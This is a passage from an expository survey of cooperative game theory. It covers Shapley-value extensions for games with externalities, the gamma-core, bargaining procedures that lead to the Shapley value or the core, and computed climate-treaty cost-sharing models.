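### Where a departing member goes

Suppose countries 1 and 2 cooperate and earn 18, and then country 2 leaves. If country 2 acts alone, country 1 gets 5.5, so country 2's marginal contribution was 12.5. If country 2 joins country 3 instead, those two abate more and country 1 gets 10.5, so country 2's contribution appears to be only 7.5.

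De Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, split the move into two steps. Country 2 first leaves and stands alone, and country 1 loses the full 12.5. Country 2 then merges with country 3, and country 1 regains 5. They count only the first change as country 2's marginal contribution and treat the second as an externality of the merger.

*Steady Marginality* (Skibski 2011) reverses the steps. The departing player first joins an existing group, and any move to set up on its own is a separate, later action. By this measure, country 2 contributes 7.5. Skibski argues for this order because new groups rarely form in some settings, such as party politics or the oil industry.

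When a coalition's worth depends on outsiders, Shapley's axioms allow different payment rules, depending on where departing players are expected to go. Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2018), in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, attach a probability to each place a departing player could go. They prove that if these probabilities do not depend on the players' names, exactly one payment rule satisfies the four axioms for each choice of probabilities.

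### Three answers to one small game

Take three players who earn 1 if they all cooperate. Player 1 can also earn 1 alone, but only if players 2 and 3 work together. Every other worth is zero. In a twin of this game, player 1 earns 1 alone only if players 2 and 3 stay apart. The three best-known extensions of the Shapley value divide the 1 as follows:

| Value | Player 1 needs the others together | Player 1 needs the others apart |
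|---|---|---|
| Myerson (1977) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2007) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
| De Clippel and Serrano | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |

Roger Myerson made the first proposal, which generalized the null-player axiom. If player 1 is separated from the grand coalition in the first game, players 2 and 3 are still together, so player 1 still earns 1, and Myerson's axiom assigns it the whole amount. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, object that players 2 and 3 receive nothing although player 1's earnings depend on them. The result is worse in the twin game. Myerson's value would give each player a third if player 1 could never earn anything alone, but it gives player 1 zero once player 1 can earn 1 when the others are apart.

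Macho-Stadler and her co-authors average each coalition's worth over the possible groupings of the outsiders and then take the ordinary Shapley value. Their weights match a random process in which the outsiders arrive one by one, and each newcomer is equally likely to join any given earlier arrival or to start a new group. Two outsiders are therefore together with probability 1/2. Three are all together with probability 1/3, all apart with probability 1/6, and split into a pair and a single player with probability 1/2. These weights follow from an axiom called similar influence, which requires that players 2 and 3 receive the same whether player 1 needs them together or apart. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024) support this value in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* by showing that, of all the solutions they derive from random groupings, only this one always pays nothing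 to a player who never affects any worth.

De Clippel and Serrano illustrate their objection to the averaging with a 101-player game. The grand coalition earns 1, and player 1 also earns 1 alone if the other 100 all stay apart. The random process almost never produces that grouping, so the averaged value pays everyone about 1/101. De Clippel and Serrano find this counterintuitive when only one player can earn anything alone, and their own value pays player 1 2/101. The disagreement is about what the outsiders would do. If they really did group at random, player 1 could almost never earn anything alone, and a nearly equal split would be reasonable.

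With three players, these rules differ only in the weight α that they put on the case in which the other two stay together. The case in which the other two separate gets weight 1 − α. De Clippel and Serrano's value has α = 0, and the averaged value has α = 1/2. A value that McQuillin proposed in 2009, which Skibski's measure also produces, has α = 1. Myerson's value has α = 2, so it puts a weight of −1 on the case in which the others separate. This negative weight is why player 1's pay falls in the twin game when its earnings rise.

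### The same assumption as the gamma-core

De Clippel and Serrano call their rule the externality-free value. It is the ordinary Shapley value of the game in which each coalition has the worth it would have if all outsiders stood alone. Pham Do and Norde had derived the same rule from other axioms. The rule assumes that, when the random line of arrivals is run backwards, players leave the grand coalition one at a time and each stands alone after leaving, so every outsider is alone when only the members of S remain.

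In the pollution game, those worths are the gamma worths. Chander (2015) points out in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* that the gamma-core is also the ordinary core of this game. Both rules therefore use the same worths, so the earlier theorems on when the Shapley value is in the core apply directly.

The externality-free value does not depend on anything else in the partition function. De Clippel and Serrano derive it from three requirements: efficiency (the payments add up to v(N)), players' names not mattering, and each player's pay depending only on that player's first-step contributions. With three players, v(1; 23) is not part of any first-step contribution of player 2 or player 3, so their pay cannot depend on it. Because the three payments must add up to v(N), player 1's pay cannot depend on it either.

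This is a serious omission in a treaty, because v(1; 23) is what country 1 gets by leaving if the others stay together. De Clippel and Serrano agree that the value alone should not determine the payments when externalities matter. They use it as a reference point and ask how far externalities could justify moving the payments away from it.

### How far externalities can move the payments

For this they replace the first-step requirement with a weaker one, monotonicity. If all of a player's contributions rise or stay the same, whatever group the player might join after leaving, its pay must not fall. Many rules meet this requirement, but it limits what they can pay. Let ε<sub>i</sub> be the amount that player i gains, when alone, if the other two cooperate instead of separating. With three players, every monotonic rule that is efficient and ignores names pays player i at least

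$$\sigma_i+\tfrac16\bigl[\min(0,\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)+\min(0,\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_k)\bigr]$$

and at most

$$\sigma_i+\tfrac16\bigl[\max(0,\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)+\max(0,\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_k)\bigr],$$

where σ<sub>i</sub> is the externality-free value. With more players, similar bounds come from a linear program, but de Clippel and Serrano do not know how tight they are.

Only differences between the players' externalities affect the payments. In an example that de Clippel and Serrano take from Maskin, three players together earn 24, and the pairs earn 12 (players 1 and 2), 13 (players 1 and 3) and 14 (players 2 and 3). A player alone earns 9 if the other two cooperate and nothing if they separate. The externality is therefore 9 for every player, so the bounds coincide and every monotonic rule pays (7.5, 8, 8.5). This division is in the gamma-core, yet every player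 would rather leave and collect 9 if the other two stayed together. No rule could pay all three players 9, because that would take 27 and they earn only 24. A Shapley-type value can favour the players who gain most from free riding, but only at the others' expense.

### The three-country treaty

For the three countries, the externality-free value is (12.92, 18.17, 22.92). Country 1, for example, adds 5.5 when it comes first, 8 when it joins country 2, 10.5 when it joins country 3 and 24 when it comes last, so its average is 5.5/3 + 8/6 + 10.5/6 + 24/3 = 12.92. The externalities are 5, 8 and 9, so a monotonic rule can pay country 1 between 11.75 and 12.92, country 2 between 18 and 18.67, and country 3 between 22.92 and 23.75.

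| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Who gains by leaving alone if the others stay together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | |
| Leaving alone while the others stay together | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 | |
| Chander–Tulkens rule | 9.67 | 18.33 | 26 | Country 1 |
| w-value | 18 | 18 | 18 | Country 3 |
| Leavers' payoffs plus equal shares of the rest | 11.5 | 19 | 23.5 | Nobody |
| **Externality-free value** | **12.92** | **18.17** | **22.92** | **Nobody** |
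| Averaged value (α = 1/2) | 12.33 | 18.33 | 23.33 | Nobody |
| McQuillin's value (α = 1) | 11.75 | 18.5 | 23.75 | Nobody |
| Myerson's value (α = 2) | 10.58 | 18.83 | 24.58 | Nobody |

All seven payment rules in the table give payoffs in the gamma-core. The externality-free value also pays each country more than it would get by leaving while the other two kept cooperating, even though the rule ignores that payoff from leaving. The margin is small for country 2 (0.17) and country 3 (0.42). Every other monotonic rule also keeps all three countries in, because even the lower bounds on their payments are at least as high as their payoffs from leaving. For country 2, the two are equal.

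The reason is that both the gains from free riding and the Shapley value's shares of the surplus are fairly even. If country 1 leaves and the others stay together, they abate 5 units more than they would separately. Each unit is worth 1 to country 1, so it gains 5. Country 2 would gain 8 (4 extra units worth 2 each), and country 3 would gain 9 (3 extra units worth 3 each). These gains are close together because a country that values abatement highly has partners who value it less and so do less extra abatement.

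The treaty's total gain is 25. Of this, countries 1 and 2 could gain 2.5 as a pair, countries 1 and 3 could gain 5, and countries 2 and 3 could gain 6.5. The remaining 11 requires all three. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally among the countries needed for it. Compared with no treaty, countries 1, 2 and 3 therefore gain 7.42, 8.17 and 9.42, enough to cover 5, 8 and 9. Under the Chander–Tulkens rule, country 1 gains only 4.17.

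### What changes with other countries

A small change in the countries' benefits can make the treaty's stability depend on which extension is used. Suppose that a unit of abatement is worth 2 to country 1 instead of 1, so that the benefits are 2, 2 and 3. The treaty is then worth 73.5, and the externality-free value pays 22.58, 22.58 and 28.33. Country 3 leaves, because it could get 28.5 on its own if the others stay together. The averaged value would pay 28.67 to country 3 and still give each of the other two more than the 22 it could get by leaving, so the treaty would hold.

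Adding a country can even make it impossible for any payment rule to satisfy every member. If a second country like country 1 joins the original three, the treaty is worth 98, but the four countries could get 18.5, 18.5, 32 and 40.5 by leaving alone, a total of 109.5.

Greater inequality among countries can make a treaty more stable. In the treaty among three countries with a benefit of 1 and a fourth with a benefit of 5, the externality-free value gives internal stability without any adjustment. It pays the large country 58, more than the 57.5 it would get by leaving, and each small country 23.33, more than the 21.5 it would get by leaving. The Chander–Tulkens rule would pay each small country only 17.25. Macho-Stadler and colleagues report a similar pattern in Liu, Lindroos and Sandal's model of the Norwegian spring-spawning herring fishery. Norway, Russia and the other fishing countries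 share the gains by the externality-free value, and full cooperation is more likely to be stable when they differ more in efficiency.

None of these changes takes the value out of the gamma-core. The externality-free value is certain to be in the gamma-core if the gamma worths form a convex game, by Shapley's 1971 theorem. In this pollution example they always do. If B is the sum of all countries' benefits per unit, a group of s countries whose own benefits add up to b has a gamma worth of

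$$Bb+\Bigl(\frac{s}{2}-1\Bigr)b^2.$$

The amount a country adds to this total never falls as the group it joins grows, whatever the number of countries and their benefits. This need not hold in other games. The three firms that earn 94 together have no externalities, so their gamma-core is the same as their core, and their Shapley value lies outside it.

### When full cooperation is worth having

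So far, the grand coalition has always produced the largest total, which superadditivity ensures when there are no externalities. Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, showed that a natural extension of superadditivity to games with externalities does not ensure this.

Suppose that three players earn 4 each when they are all apart, or 12 in total. If two of them merge, the pair earns 9 and the third player's earnings fall to 1. All three together earn 11. Each merger raises the combined earnings of those who take part, since 9 is more than 4 + 4 and 11 is more than 9 + 1. But a payment rule that held all three together would leave them with less in total than they earned apart.

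The trouble comes from negative externalities. If mergers help outsiders or leave them unaffected, every profitable merger also raises the total. The trouble also depends on these three players being unable to go back to acting separately once they have merged. Countries in a climate treaty, by contrast, could always agree to emit what they would have emitted without one, so full cooperation can never give them a smaller total.

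Hafalir's remedy is a form of convexity. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, state it as

$$v(S\cup T;P)+v(S\cap T;P,\,S\setminus T,\,T\setminus S)\;\ge\;v(S;P,\,T\setminus S)+v(T;P,\,S\setminus T)$$

for all coalitions S and T and every grouping P of the players outside both. If S and T have no member in common, this is the rule that mergers pay. If S contains players 1 and 2 and T contains players 1 and 3, it requires

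v(N) + v(1; 2, 3) ≥ v(12; 3) + v(13; 2).

Each pair on the right earns at least as much as its two members would earn in total if all players acted alone. Player 1 belongs to both pairs, so its solo earnings count twice on the right and once on the left. Subtracting them once from each side shows that v(N) is at least the sum of the three players' solo earnings. In the example above, the condition would require the grand coalition to earn at least 9 + 9 − 4 = 14.

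Hafalir proved that under this condition the grand coalition is efficient for any number of players and the gamma worths are convex. The gamma-core is therefore nonempty and contains the externality-free value. The three-country treaty meets the condition. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues propose a stricter definition of convexity that also compares coalitions facing different groupings of outsiders. They prove that this definition allows only negative externalities, so it excludes every treaty whose members' cooperation benefits the countries that stay out.

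## Bargaining models: whether the coalition forms under each rule

An allocation is in the core if no group would gain by leaving once everyone has joined and agreed on the shares. This definition doesn't specify who makes the offers, what happens after a refusal, or whether the players ever reach such an agreement. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, surveys bargaining models that address these questions for the core, and similar models exist for the Shapley value. Economists write down the moves open to each player and look for equilibria, in which no player could do better at any stage by acting differently.

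### Bidding for the right to propose

David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein designed a procedure that leads to the Shapley value in *Bidding for the surplus* (2001). Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure*, set out its steps:

1. Each player names a payment, called a bid, to each of the others.
2. The player whose bids to the others exceed their bids to it by the most becomes the proposer and pays what it bid. A draw settles ties.
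3. The proposer offers each of the others a further sum. If they all accept, it collects v(N) and pays them.
4. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves for good with its solo worth, minus the bids it has paid. The others keep those bids and start again without it.

Suppose the three firms earn 94 together and firm 1 is the proposer. If firm 2 or firm 3 refuses its offer, those two continue as a pair and divide the 66 they earn together into 30.5 and 35.5, the Shapley value of the two-firm game. Firm 1 therefore has to offer them these amounts, which leaves it 28. This is its full marginal contribution to the grand coalition and more than the 25 it would get after a refusal.

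Since a proposer keeps its full marginal contribution, the firms compete for the role. In equilibrium, each firm bids to each of the others exactly what that firm would lose if the bidder withdrew:

| Proposer | Bids it pays | Offers it then makes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | −7 to firm 2, 5 to firm 3 | 30.5 to firm 2, 35.5 to firm 3 | 30 |
| Firm 2 | −7 to firm 1, 8.5 to firm 3 | 37 to firm 1, 32 to firm 3 | 23.5 |
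| Firm 3 | 5 to firm 1, 8.5 to firm 2 | 25 to firm 1, 15 to firm 2 | 40.5 |

A bid of −7 means the other firm pays the proposer 7. Whichever firm wins, the firms receive their Shapley payments of 30, 23.5 and 40.5, so none has a reason to change its bids.

A proposer does better with an agreement than with a refusal if it adds more to the group of all the others than it would earn alone. This is true of all three firms, which add 28, 25 and 54 and would earn 25, 15 and 20 alone. They therefore stay together even though their Shapley value is outside the core. Firms 2 and 3 together receive 64 and could earn 66 as a pair, but they could keep the whole 66 only by leaving before the bidding, which the procedure does not allow. If they refuse an offer from firm 1, they earn the 66 but have already paid firm 1 a net 2 in bids. If firm 2 or firm 3 is the proposer and is refused, it has to leave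 alone.

Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, use a similar procedure without bids. The proposer is chosen at random and, if its offer is refused, leaves with some probability. If a refused proposer always leaves, the three firms end up with (28, 30.5, 35.5), (37, 25, 32) or (25, 15, 54), depending on which firm proposes. The average of these allocations is the Shapley value, but only the third is in the core.

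In Faruk Gul's 1989 model, players meet in pairs at random and one offers to buy the other out. As the time between meetings shrinks, payoffs approach the Shapley value. The result covers only efficient equilibria, so it assumes the players realise the full gain and does not explain why they would.

### Offers that any group can make

Perry and Reny (1994), in *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core*, aimed to stay close to the usual story behind the core, in which any group that can do better makes its own deal. Time is continuous in their model, so there is always time to reject a proposal outside the core. Platt describes the rules:

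- At any moment, any player may propose a coalition and a division of its worth. A new proposal replaces the one under discussion.
- A proposal becomes binding once every member of the proposed coalition agrees to it. The members can later change their shares or admit others, but only unanimously, and they cannot switch to another coalition.
- Any member of a binding coalition can end its negotiations, and all its members then collect their agreed shares.
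- Anyone who never settles gets their solo worth.

Suppose the three firms are about to settle on the Shapley value, under which firm 3 would get 40.5. Firm 2 could propose a pair with firm 3 that pays 24.5 to firm 2 and 41.5 to firm 3. Firm 1 might try to stop this by proposing its own pair with firm 3, which pays 42 to firm 3 and 27 to firm 1. Perry and Reny consider only strategies that depend on the current state of the negotiations, not on how they got there. So if firm 1 would agree to pay 42 to firm 3 after firm 2's proposal, it would also agree before it, and firm 3 would have proposed that deal instead of settling for 40.5. This reasoning rules out every allocation outside the core. The theorem covers games in which every coalition could also divide its own worth stably.

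Platt's example shows how much depends on this restriction. In a procedure Roger Lagunoff proposed in 1994, players start from an existing division and each makes one proposal in turn. A coalition forms only if all its members make the same proposal, and everyone outside it is then on their own. Suppose the existing division gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 1, 4 and 1. Players 1 and 3 could get 2 each as a pair, players 2 and 3 could get 3 each, and a player alone gets nothing.

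If player 1 proposed a pair with player 3, player 2 would lose everything, so player 2 would offer to pair with player 3 instead, with each getting 3. Player 3 would accept, leaving player 1 with nothing. Player 1 foresees this and proposes no change, so a division outside the core persists. Player 2 makes its offer only in response to player 1, because it prefers its current 4 to the 3 it would get in the new pair. Perry and Reny's restriction rules out such conditional offers.

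Competition among outside recruiters can also lead to the core. Platt's survey also describes a procedure that Pérez-Castrillo proposed in 1994. Recruiters announce what they would pay each player, then take turns assembling coalitions and collecting their worth. At the Shapley payments, a recruiter could hire just firms 2 and 3 for 64 and collect 66. Rivals would outbid each other for those two firms until no recruiter could make a profit, and the resulting payments are in the core.

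The core usually contains many allocations, and who proposes can determine which one results. *Noncooperative selection of the core* (2002) matches each core allocation to a bargaining game with a random proposer in which that allocation is the expected outcome. This works if each player's chance of proposing equals its share of the total gain. To reach (27, 23, 44), for example, firm 3 would have to propose 71% of the time and firm 1 6% of the time.

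All these procedures need enforcement. In the bidding procedure, players cannot reclaim bids they have paid, and a rejected proposer cannot return. In Perry and Reny's procedure, members of a binding coalition cannot accept a better offer from outside. The main difference is that a group can leave together in Perry and Reny's procedure, whereas players leave one at a time in the bidding procedure. When there are externalities, how players leave also determines which Shapley-type value results. De Clippel and Serrano note that simple adaptations of the bidding procedure and of Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure lead to the externality-free value.

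### Paying each member on joining

The random order of arrival used to calculate the Shapley value also suggests a way to assemble a coalition, in which players join one at a time and each immediately receives its marginal contribution. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, asks whether players would join when their turn comes.

At each step, one of the players still outside the coalition is picked at random. That player either joins at once or lets another outsider go first, and a player who waits may get another turn later. The last player has to join. Entry is voluntary if joining at once is always a player's best choice, given that the others join when picked.

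Suppose two identical firms earn 10 each alone and 30 together. If each is paid what it adds by joining, the first to join receives 10 and the second receives 20. Averaged over both orders, each firm would get 15, which is the Shapley value and in the core. That division is stable, but each firm does better by joining second, so whichever is picked first waits for the other to join.

Lim proves that in a convex game, entry is voluntary under these payments only if the game is additive, meaning that every coalition earns the sum of its members' solo earnings. If players can gain anything from cooperation, some player adds more after others have joined and so prefers to wait.

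The result extends to all superadditive games. The first player to join receives only its solo worth, and a player who joins later always adds at least its solo worth. A player is therefore willing to go first only if it would never add more by joining later, and if this is true of every player, the game is additive. In the example of three firms that earn 94 together, firm 1 gets 25 if it joins first and expects 32.5 if it steps aside.

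Waiting is easy in the model because delay costs nothing and everybody is committed to joining in the end. With two identical firms, neither would step aside if waiting cost it more than 10. Lim's result is about delay and does not show that the coalition would fail to form.

### Passing part of the gain to earlier members

If the second firm to join gives 5 of its 20 to the first, each gets 15 in either order and neither has a reason to wait. In general, if the first firm to join adds d<sub>0</sub> and the second adds d<sub>1</sub>, the smallest transfer that makes entry voluntary is (d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>0</sub>)/2, or zero if d<sub>1</sub> is no larger than d<sub>0</sub>.

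With three identical players, let u be how much more the second to join adds than the first, and w how much more the third adds than the second. The second player passes q<sub>1</sub> to the first, and the third passes q<sub>2</sub> to each of the other two. Entry is voluntary if

$$q_1+q_2\ge\frac{2u+w}{3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3q_2-q_1\ge w.$$

The left inequality makes first place worth taking, and the right one does the same for second place. Of the transfers that satisfy both, Lim selects those that minimize the sum of squared changes to the original payments over all possible steps.

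Suppose a third firm joins the two firms and adds 30, so the three together earn 60. Then u and w are both 10, q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> are both 5, and every firm gets 20, whatever its place in the order of joining. If the third firm adds only 24, the selected transfers are 4.8 and 3.2, and the firms get 18, 18.4 and 17.6 in order of joining. A firm is then indifferent about giving up first place but would rather be second than last. Lim's rule equalises the three payments whenever w is at least half of u.

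A bookkeeping method achieves voluntary entry in any game and for any division of v(N). It specifies how to divide the worth of every coalition that might form along the way, and the division for N is the intended final one. Whenever someone joins, each member receives the difference between its new share and its old one. A player's payments add up to its final share no matter when it joins, so it gains nothing by waiting.

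The drawback is that members may have to give money back. If the intended division is the Shapley value and firms 2 and 3 join first, they together hold 66 and must return 2 when firm 1 joins. A group S that joins first holds v(S) and ends up with x(S). An allocation is therefore in the core exactly when, whichever group joins first, it does not have to give money back in total as the others join.

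Lim also studies a version in which existing members share equally whatever a newcomer passes on. This restriction and the requirement of voluntary entry together determine the final division. In the glove market with one left glove and two right gloves, the left-glove owner gets 7/12 and each of the others gets 5/24. This allocation is a weighted average of the Shapley value, with weight 3/4, and an equal split, with weight 1/4. If no payment may be negative, the left-glove owner's share falls to 12/23. The core would give the right-glove owners nothing. Here they receive more than their Shapley value because they would otherwise avoid joining early, when they add nothing.

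In another of Lim's examples, equal sharing makes a stable division unstable. Players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, and player 3 never adds anything. The Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is in the core, but the equal-sharing version pays (11/24, 11/24, 1/12). If player 2 arrives after players 1 and 3, it has to give up some of its payoff to make player 1 willing to come early, and equal sharing gives player 3 as much as player 1. The resulting division is outside the core because players 1 and 2 together get 11/12 but could earn 1 without player 3.

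### Whether existing members gain from newcomers

Existing members may also have a reason to keep others out. Yves Sprumont introduced population monotonic schemes in 1990 to study this problem. Such a scheme sets each member's payment in every possible coalition so that no member's payment falls when the coalition grows.

In a convex game, dividing each coalition's worth among its members by the Shapley value of that coalition's own game gives a scheme of this kind. *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games* (Andreescu and Šunić, 2009) proves this by comparing a random order of arrival of all the players with the same order after everyone outside a coalition A is removed. Everyone ahead of a member of A in the shorter order is also ahead of it in the full order, so by convexity the member adds at least as much in the full order. Averaging over all orders shows that the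 member's Shapley value is at least as high in the grand coalition as in A.

This also solves the problem of waiting in convex games. If a coalition pays each newcomer its Shapley value in the enlarged coalition and raises the other members' pay to their new Shapley values, no player gains by joining late and no member has to give money back.

Any rule under which nobody prefers a smaller coalition selects core allocations in convex games, because each group then receives at least what it could divide on its own. The converse is false. In an example from Andreescu and Šunić, players 1 and 2 earn 2 together, players 1 and 3 earn 2, players 2 and 3 earn 1, all three earn 4, and nobody earns anything alone. Their rule always selects core allocations in convex games, and here it pays player 1 3 and the other two players 1/2 each. If players 1 and 2 formed a pair, the rule would pay each of them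 1, so player 2 would rather keep player 3 out.

Without convexity, newcomers can also hurt existing members under the Shapley value. Firms 1 and 3 receive Shapley payments of 37 and 32 as a pair, but firm 1's payment falls to 30 when firm 2 joins. A core allocation can avoid this conflict. Suppose the three firms plan to divide the 94 as (27, 23, 44). As pairs, firms 1 and 3 could receive 26 and 43, firms 2 and 3 could receive 22.5 and 43.5, and firms 1 and 2 could keep their solo earnings. Then no firm loses when the third joins.

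Sprumont showed that a population monotonic scheme exists for every three-player game in which each coalition's own game has a nonempty core. With four players, one may not exist. For example, suppose two players each own a left glove, two each own a right glove, and a matching pair is worth 1. In any group of three, the player with the scarce glove must receive the whole 1, because otherwise that player and one of the others could earn more as a pair. Each of the four players has the scarce glove in some group of three, so a population monotonic scheme would have to pay each of them at least 1 when all four are together, but the four earn only 2 in total.

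### Players who arrive over time

A start-up must pay its founders before everyone has joined. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2025) studies coalitions that must divide each increase in worth among the members present, without knowing who will join later and without taking back earlier payments.

The Shapley value of the current coalition does not always fit this setting. Suppose the owner of a left glove and the owner of a right glove have arrived, and the Shapley value pays each of them half a dollar. When a second right glove arrives, the first right-glove owner's Shapley value drops to one sixth of a dollar, but that player has already been paid half a dollar. Paying each player their marginal contribution avoids this conflict but rewards late arrival, as in Lim's model.

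Ge and colleagues showed earlier that, in general, no rule can at once avoid taking money back, give players no reason to delay joining, and pay each player their Shapley value on average over random arrival orders. Convex games are an exception because no member's Shapley value falls when someone joins.

Aziz and colleagues keep the first two requirements and replace the third. They require that a newcomer who raises the worth receives something at once, that each earlier member on whom the current worth depends gets part of every increase, and that players who add nothing to any coalition of those present have received nothing. Splitting each increase equally among all contributing members meets these conditions, but finding out who contributes may require knowing the worths of exponentially many coalitions. Aziz and colleagues prove that every equal-splitting rule that meets the conditions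 has this problem.

Aziz and colleagues solve this with unequal shares. They go through the members present from the latest arrival to the earliest and drop each one whose removal leaves the worth unchanged. The remaining members divide the increase, with earlier arrivals getting at least as large a share as later ones. This requires computing on the order of n² worths. The conditions do not protect groups, though. If the owner of the left glove arrives first, that owner shares the dollar with whichever right-glove owner comes next, but could get nearly all of it by making the two right-glove owners compete.

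### Choosing partners under a fixed payment rule

Players may also choose their partners knowing how each coalition will divide its worth. In de Clippel and Serrano's model, players first form coalitions. Each coalition then pays its members their Shapley values in the game restricted to that coalition, so no player can offer a partner a larger share.

In one of their examples, players earn nothing alone, the pairs earn 16 (players 1 and 2), 14 (players 1 and 3) and 12 (players 2 and 3), and all three together earn 18. The Shapley value divides the 18 as (7, 6, 5), but players 1 and 2 would get 8 each as a pair. No other coalition offers either of them as much, so they leave player 3 out, and total earnings fall from 18 to 16. The Shapley value is only part of the cause, because this game has an empty core. Each player belongs to two pairs, so giving every pair at least what it could earn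 by itself would take half of 16 + 14 + 12, or 21, which is more than the 18 available.

In this model, the Shapley value can keep the three firms that jointly earn 94 in one coalition, even though it lies outside their core. A pair that leaves must also divide its earnings by the Shapley value, so no group can leave and make all its members better off. For example, firm 2 would rather pair with firm 3 because its pay would rise from 23.5 to 30.5, but firm 3's pay would fall from 40.5 to 35.5.

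The result is less secure in a version of the model where the firms announce their partners one after another. A coalition then forms only if all its members announce it. If firm 2 speaks before firm 3, it names the pair of firms 2 and 3, and firm 3's best reply is to agree. If firm 3 speaks before firm 2, it names all three firms, and the others' best reply is to agree. So the grand coalition forms in three of the six possible orders. In the other three, the pair forms and the total falls from 94 to 91.

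De Clippel and Serrano prove that this cannot happen in a strictly convex game without externalities, where each player's marginal contribution rises as the coalition grows. Each player then gets more in the grand coalition than in any other, so everyone names it whatever the order.

Externalities can prevent full cooperation even when it would form without them. In Maskin's three-player example, every player gets less in the grand coalition than the 9 it would get by staying alone while the other two cooperate. Whoever speaks first therefore stays alone, the other two form a pair, and the total falls from 24 to between 21 and 23. If a player alone always earned nothing, all three would rank the grand coalition first.

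## Computed climate agreements

The three-country treaty assumes benefits of 1, 2 and 3 per unit of abatement, and with other numbers, different payment rules would have held it together. Since the 1990s, economists have replaced such numbers with estimates of what real regions would pay to cut emissions and what climate change would cost them. The main studies date from 1997 to 2011, so their dollar figures are out of date, but they show how the payment rules compare when the players are as unequal as real regions.

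### From costs and damages to worths

Van Steenberghe (2004), in *Core-stable and equitable allocations of greenhouse gas emission permits*, divides the world into six regions: the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. Time runs in decades. Output and population follow a fixed forecast, and each region chooses only what share μ of its emissions to avoid. The model then works out two costs:

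- Abatement costs a fraction of output proportional to μ<sup>2.29</sup>. In the United States, avoiding half of all emissions costs 1.4% of output.
- The remaining emissions add to the carbon in the atmosphere, and each doubling of that carbon warms the planet by 2.5 °C. Warming costs each region a fraction of its output, which rises faster than the temperature. For the same warming, this fraction is 2.4 times as high in the rest of the world as in the former Soviet Union.

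To find the gamma worths, a computer solves for one equilibrium per coalition, 63 in all. *Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions* (Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens, 2010) reports that an 18-region version of a similar model would need about 270,000 equilibria, and therefore also uses six regions.

Such a calculation shows whether a payment rule would satisfy every coalition if the estimates were right, and by what margin. It cannot show whether the remaining countries would separate after one or more left, because it assumes that they would (the gamma assumption). It also assumes that no blocs exist at the start. Chander (1998), in *International Treaties on Global Pollution*, shows that a country that would otherwise sign a worldwide treaty may refuse if some of the others have already formed a bloc, because it benefits from their abatement without joining.

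The estimates are weak. Van Steenberghe notes that published figures for the damage from a given amount of warming differ by a factor of up to 20. The model's regions are also very coarse. It treats the "rest of the world", where 70% of people live in the 2090s, as one player that has already settled its internal disagreements.

### Whether Chander–Tulkens payments satisfy every coalition

Chander and Tulkens proved that their payments are in the gamma-core if marginal damage is constant or meets an extra condition. In 1997, Marc Germain, Philippe Toint and Tulkens extended the result to pollution that accumulates, but only for damage proportional to the stock. Damage in the calibrated models is not proportional, so these theorems do not establish whether the payments are in the gamma-core of those models.

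In *Simulating coalitionally stable burden sharing agreements for the climate change problem* (2003), Eyckmans and Tulkens checked the payments for every coalition and found that each received at least its gamma worth. Their model, CWS, adapts RICE, a regional climate-economy model by William Nordhaus and Zili Yang. Regions choose investment and abatement over about three centuries, and a region's payoff is its total discounted consumption. The payments give each region its payoff without a treaty, plus a share of the gain in proportion to its discounted marginal damage.

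*Climate coalitions* (Bréchet, Gerard and Tulkens, 2007) repeated the test with updated forecasts of population, productivity and carbon intensity. If the six regions cooperated without payments, 14 coalitions in the original model and 18 in the updated one could do better by leaving. With the payments, no coalition could do better by leaving in either version.

This is good evidence that the theorem's conclusion still holds with curved damage functions, at least with six players. But it assumes that the players decide on the treaty once, at the start, for three centuries.

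### Payments that keep members in at every date

A region can gain from a treaty over three centuries as a whole but lose from, say, 2050 onwards, in which case it would sign at the start and leave in 2050. Germain and Van Steenberghe (2003), in *Constraining equitable allocations of tradable CO2 emission quotas by acceptability*, tested several rules that hand out emission permits directly by criteria such as population, output or past emissions. Under each rule, at least one region was worse off at some date than it would have been without cooperation.

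Germain, Toint, Tulkens and Aart de Zeeuw solved this problem for the core in 2003 by working backwards:

1. For the last period, they compute every coalition's gamma worth, given the carbon already in the atmosphere, and choose payments that cover all of these worths.
2. They then move back one period and do the same, on the expectation that everyone will sign the treaty in the next period whatever happens in this one.
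3. They repeat this until they reach the first period.

A coalition that leaves therefore expects to lose the treaty's benefits for one period before cooperation resumes. Permanent collapse would be a heavier penalty, so payments that deter these short departures will generally deter permanent ones too. The weak point is the expectation that everyone comes back, which Chander's defence of the gamma assumption also relies on.

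Leon Petrosjan and Georges Zaccour devised a schedule for the Shapley value in the same year. Let φ<sub>i</sub>(t) be country i's Shapley share of all the costs that remain at time t, if the countries have kept to the treaty until then. With a discount rate ρ, the country bears costs at the rate

$$\beta_i(t)=\rho\,\varphi_i(t)-\frac{d}{dt}\varphi_i(t).$$

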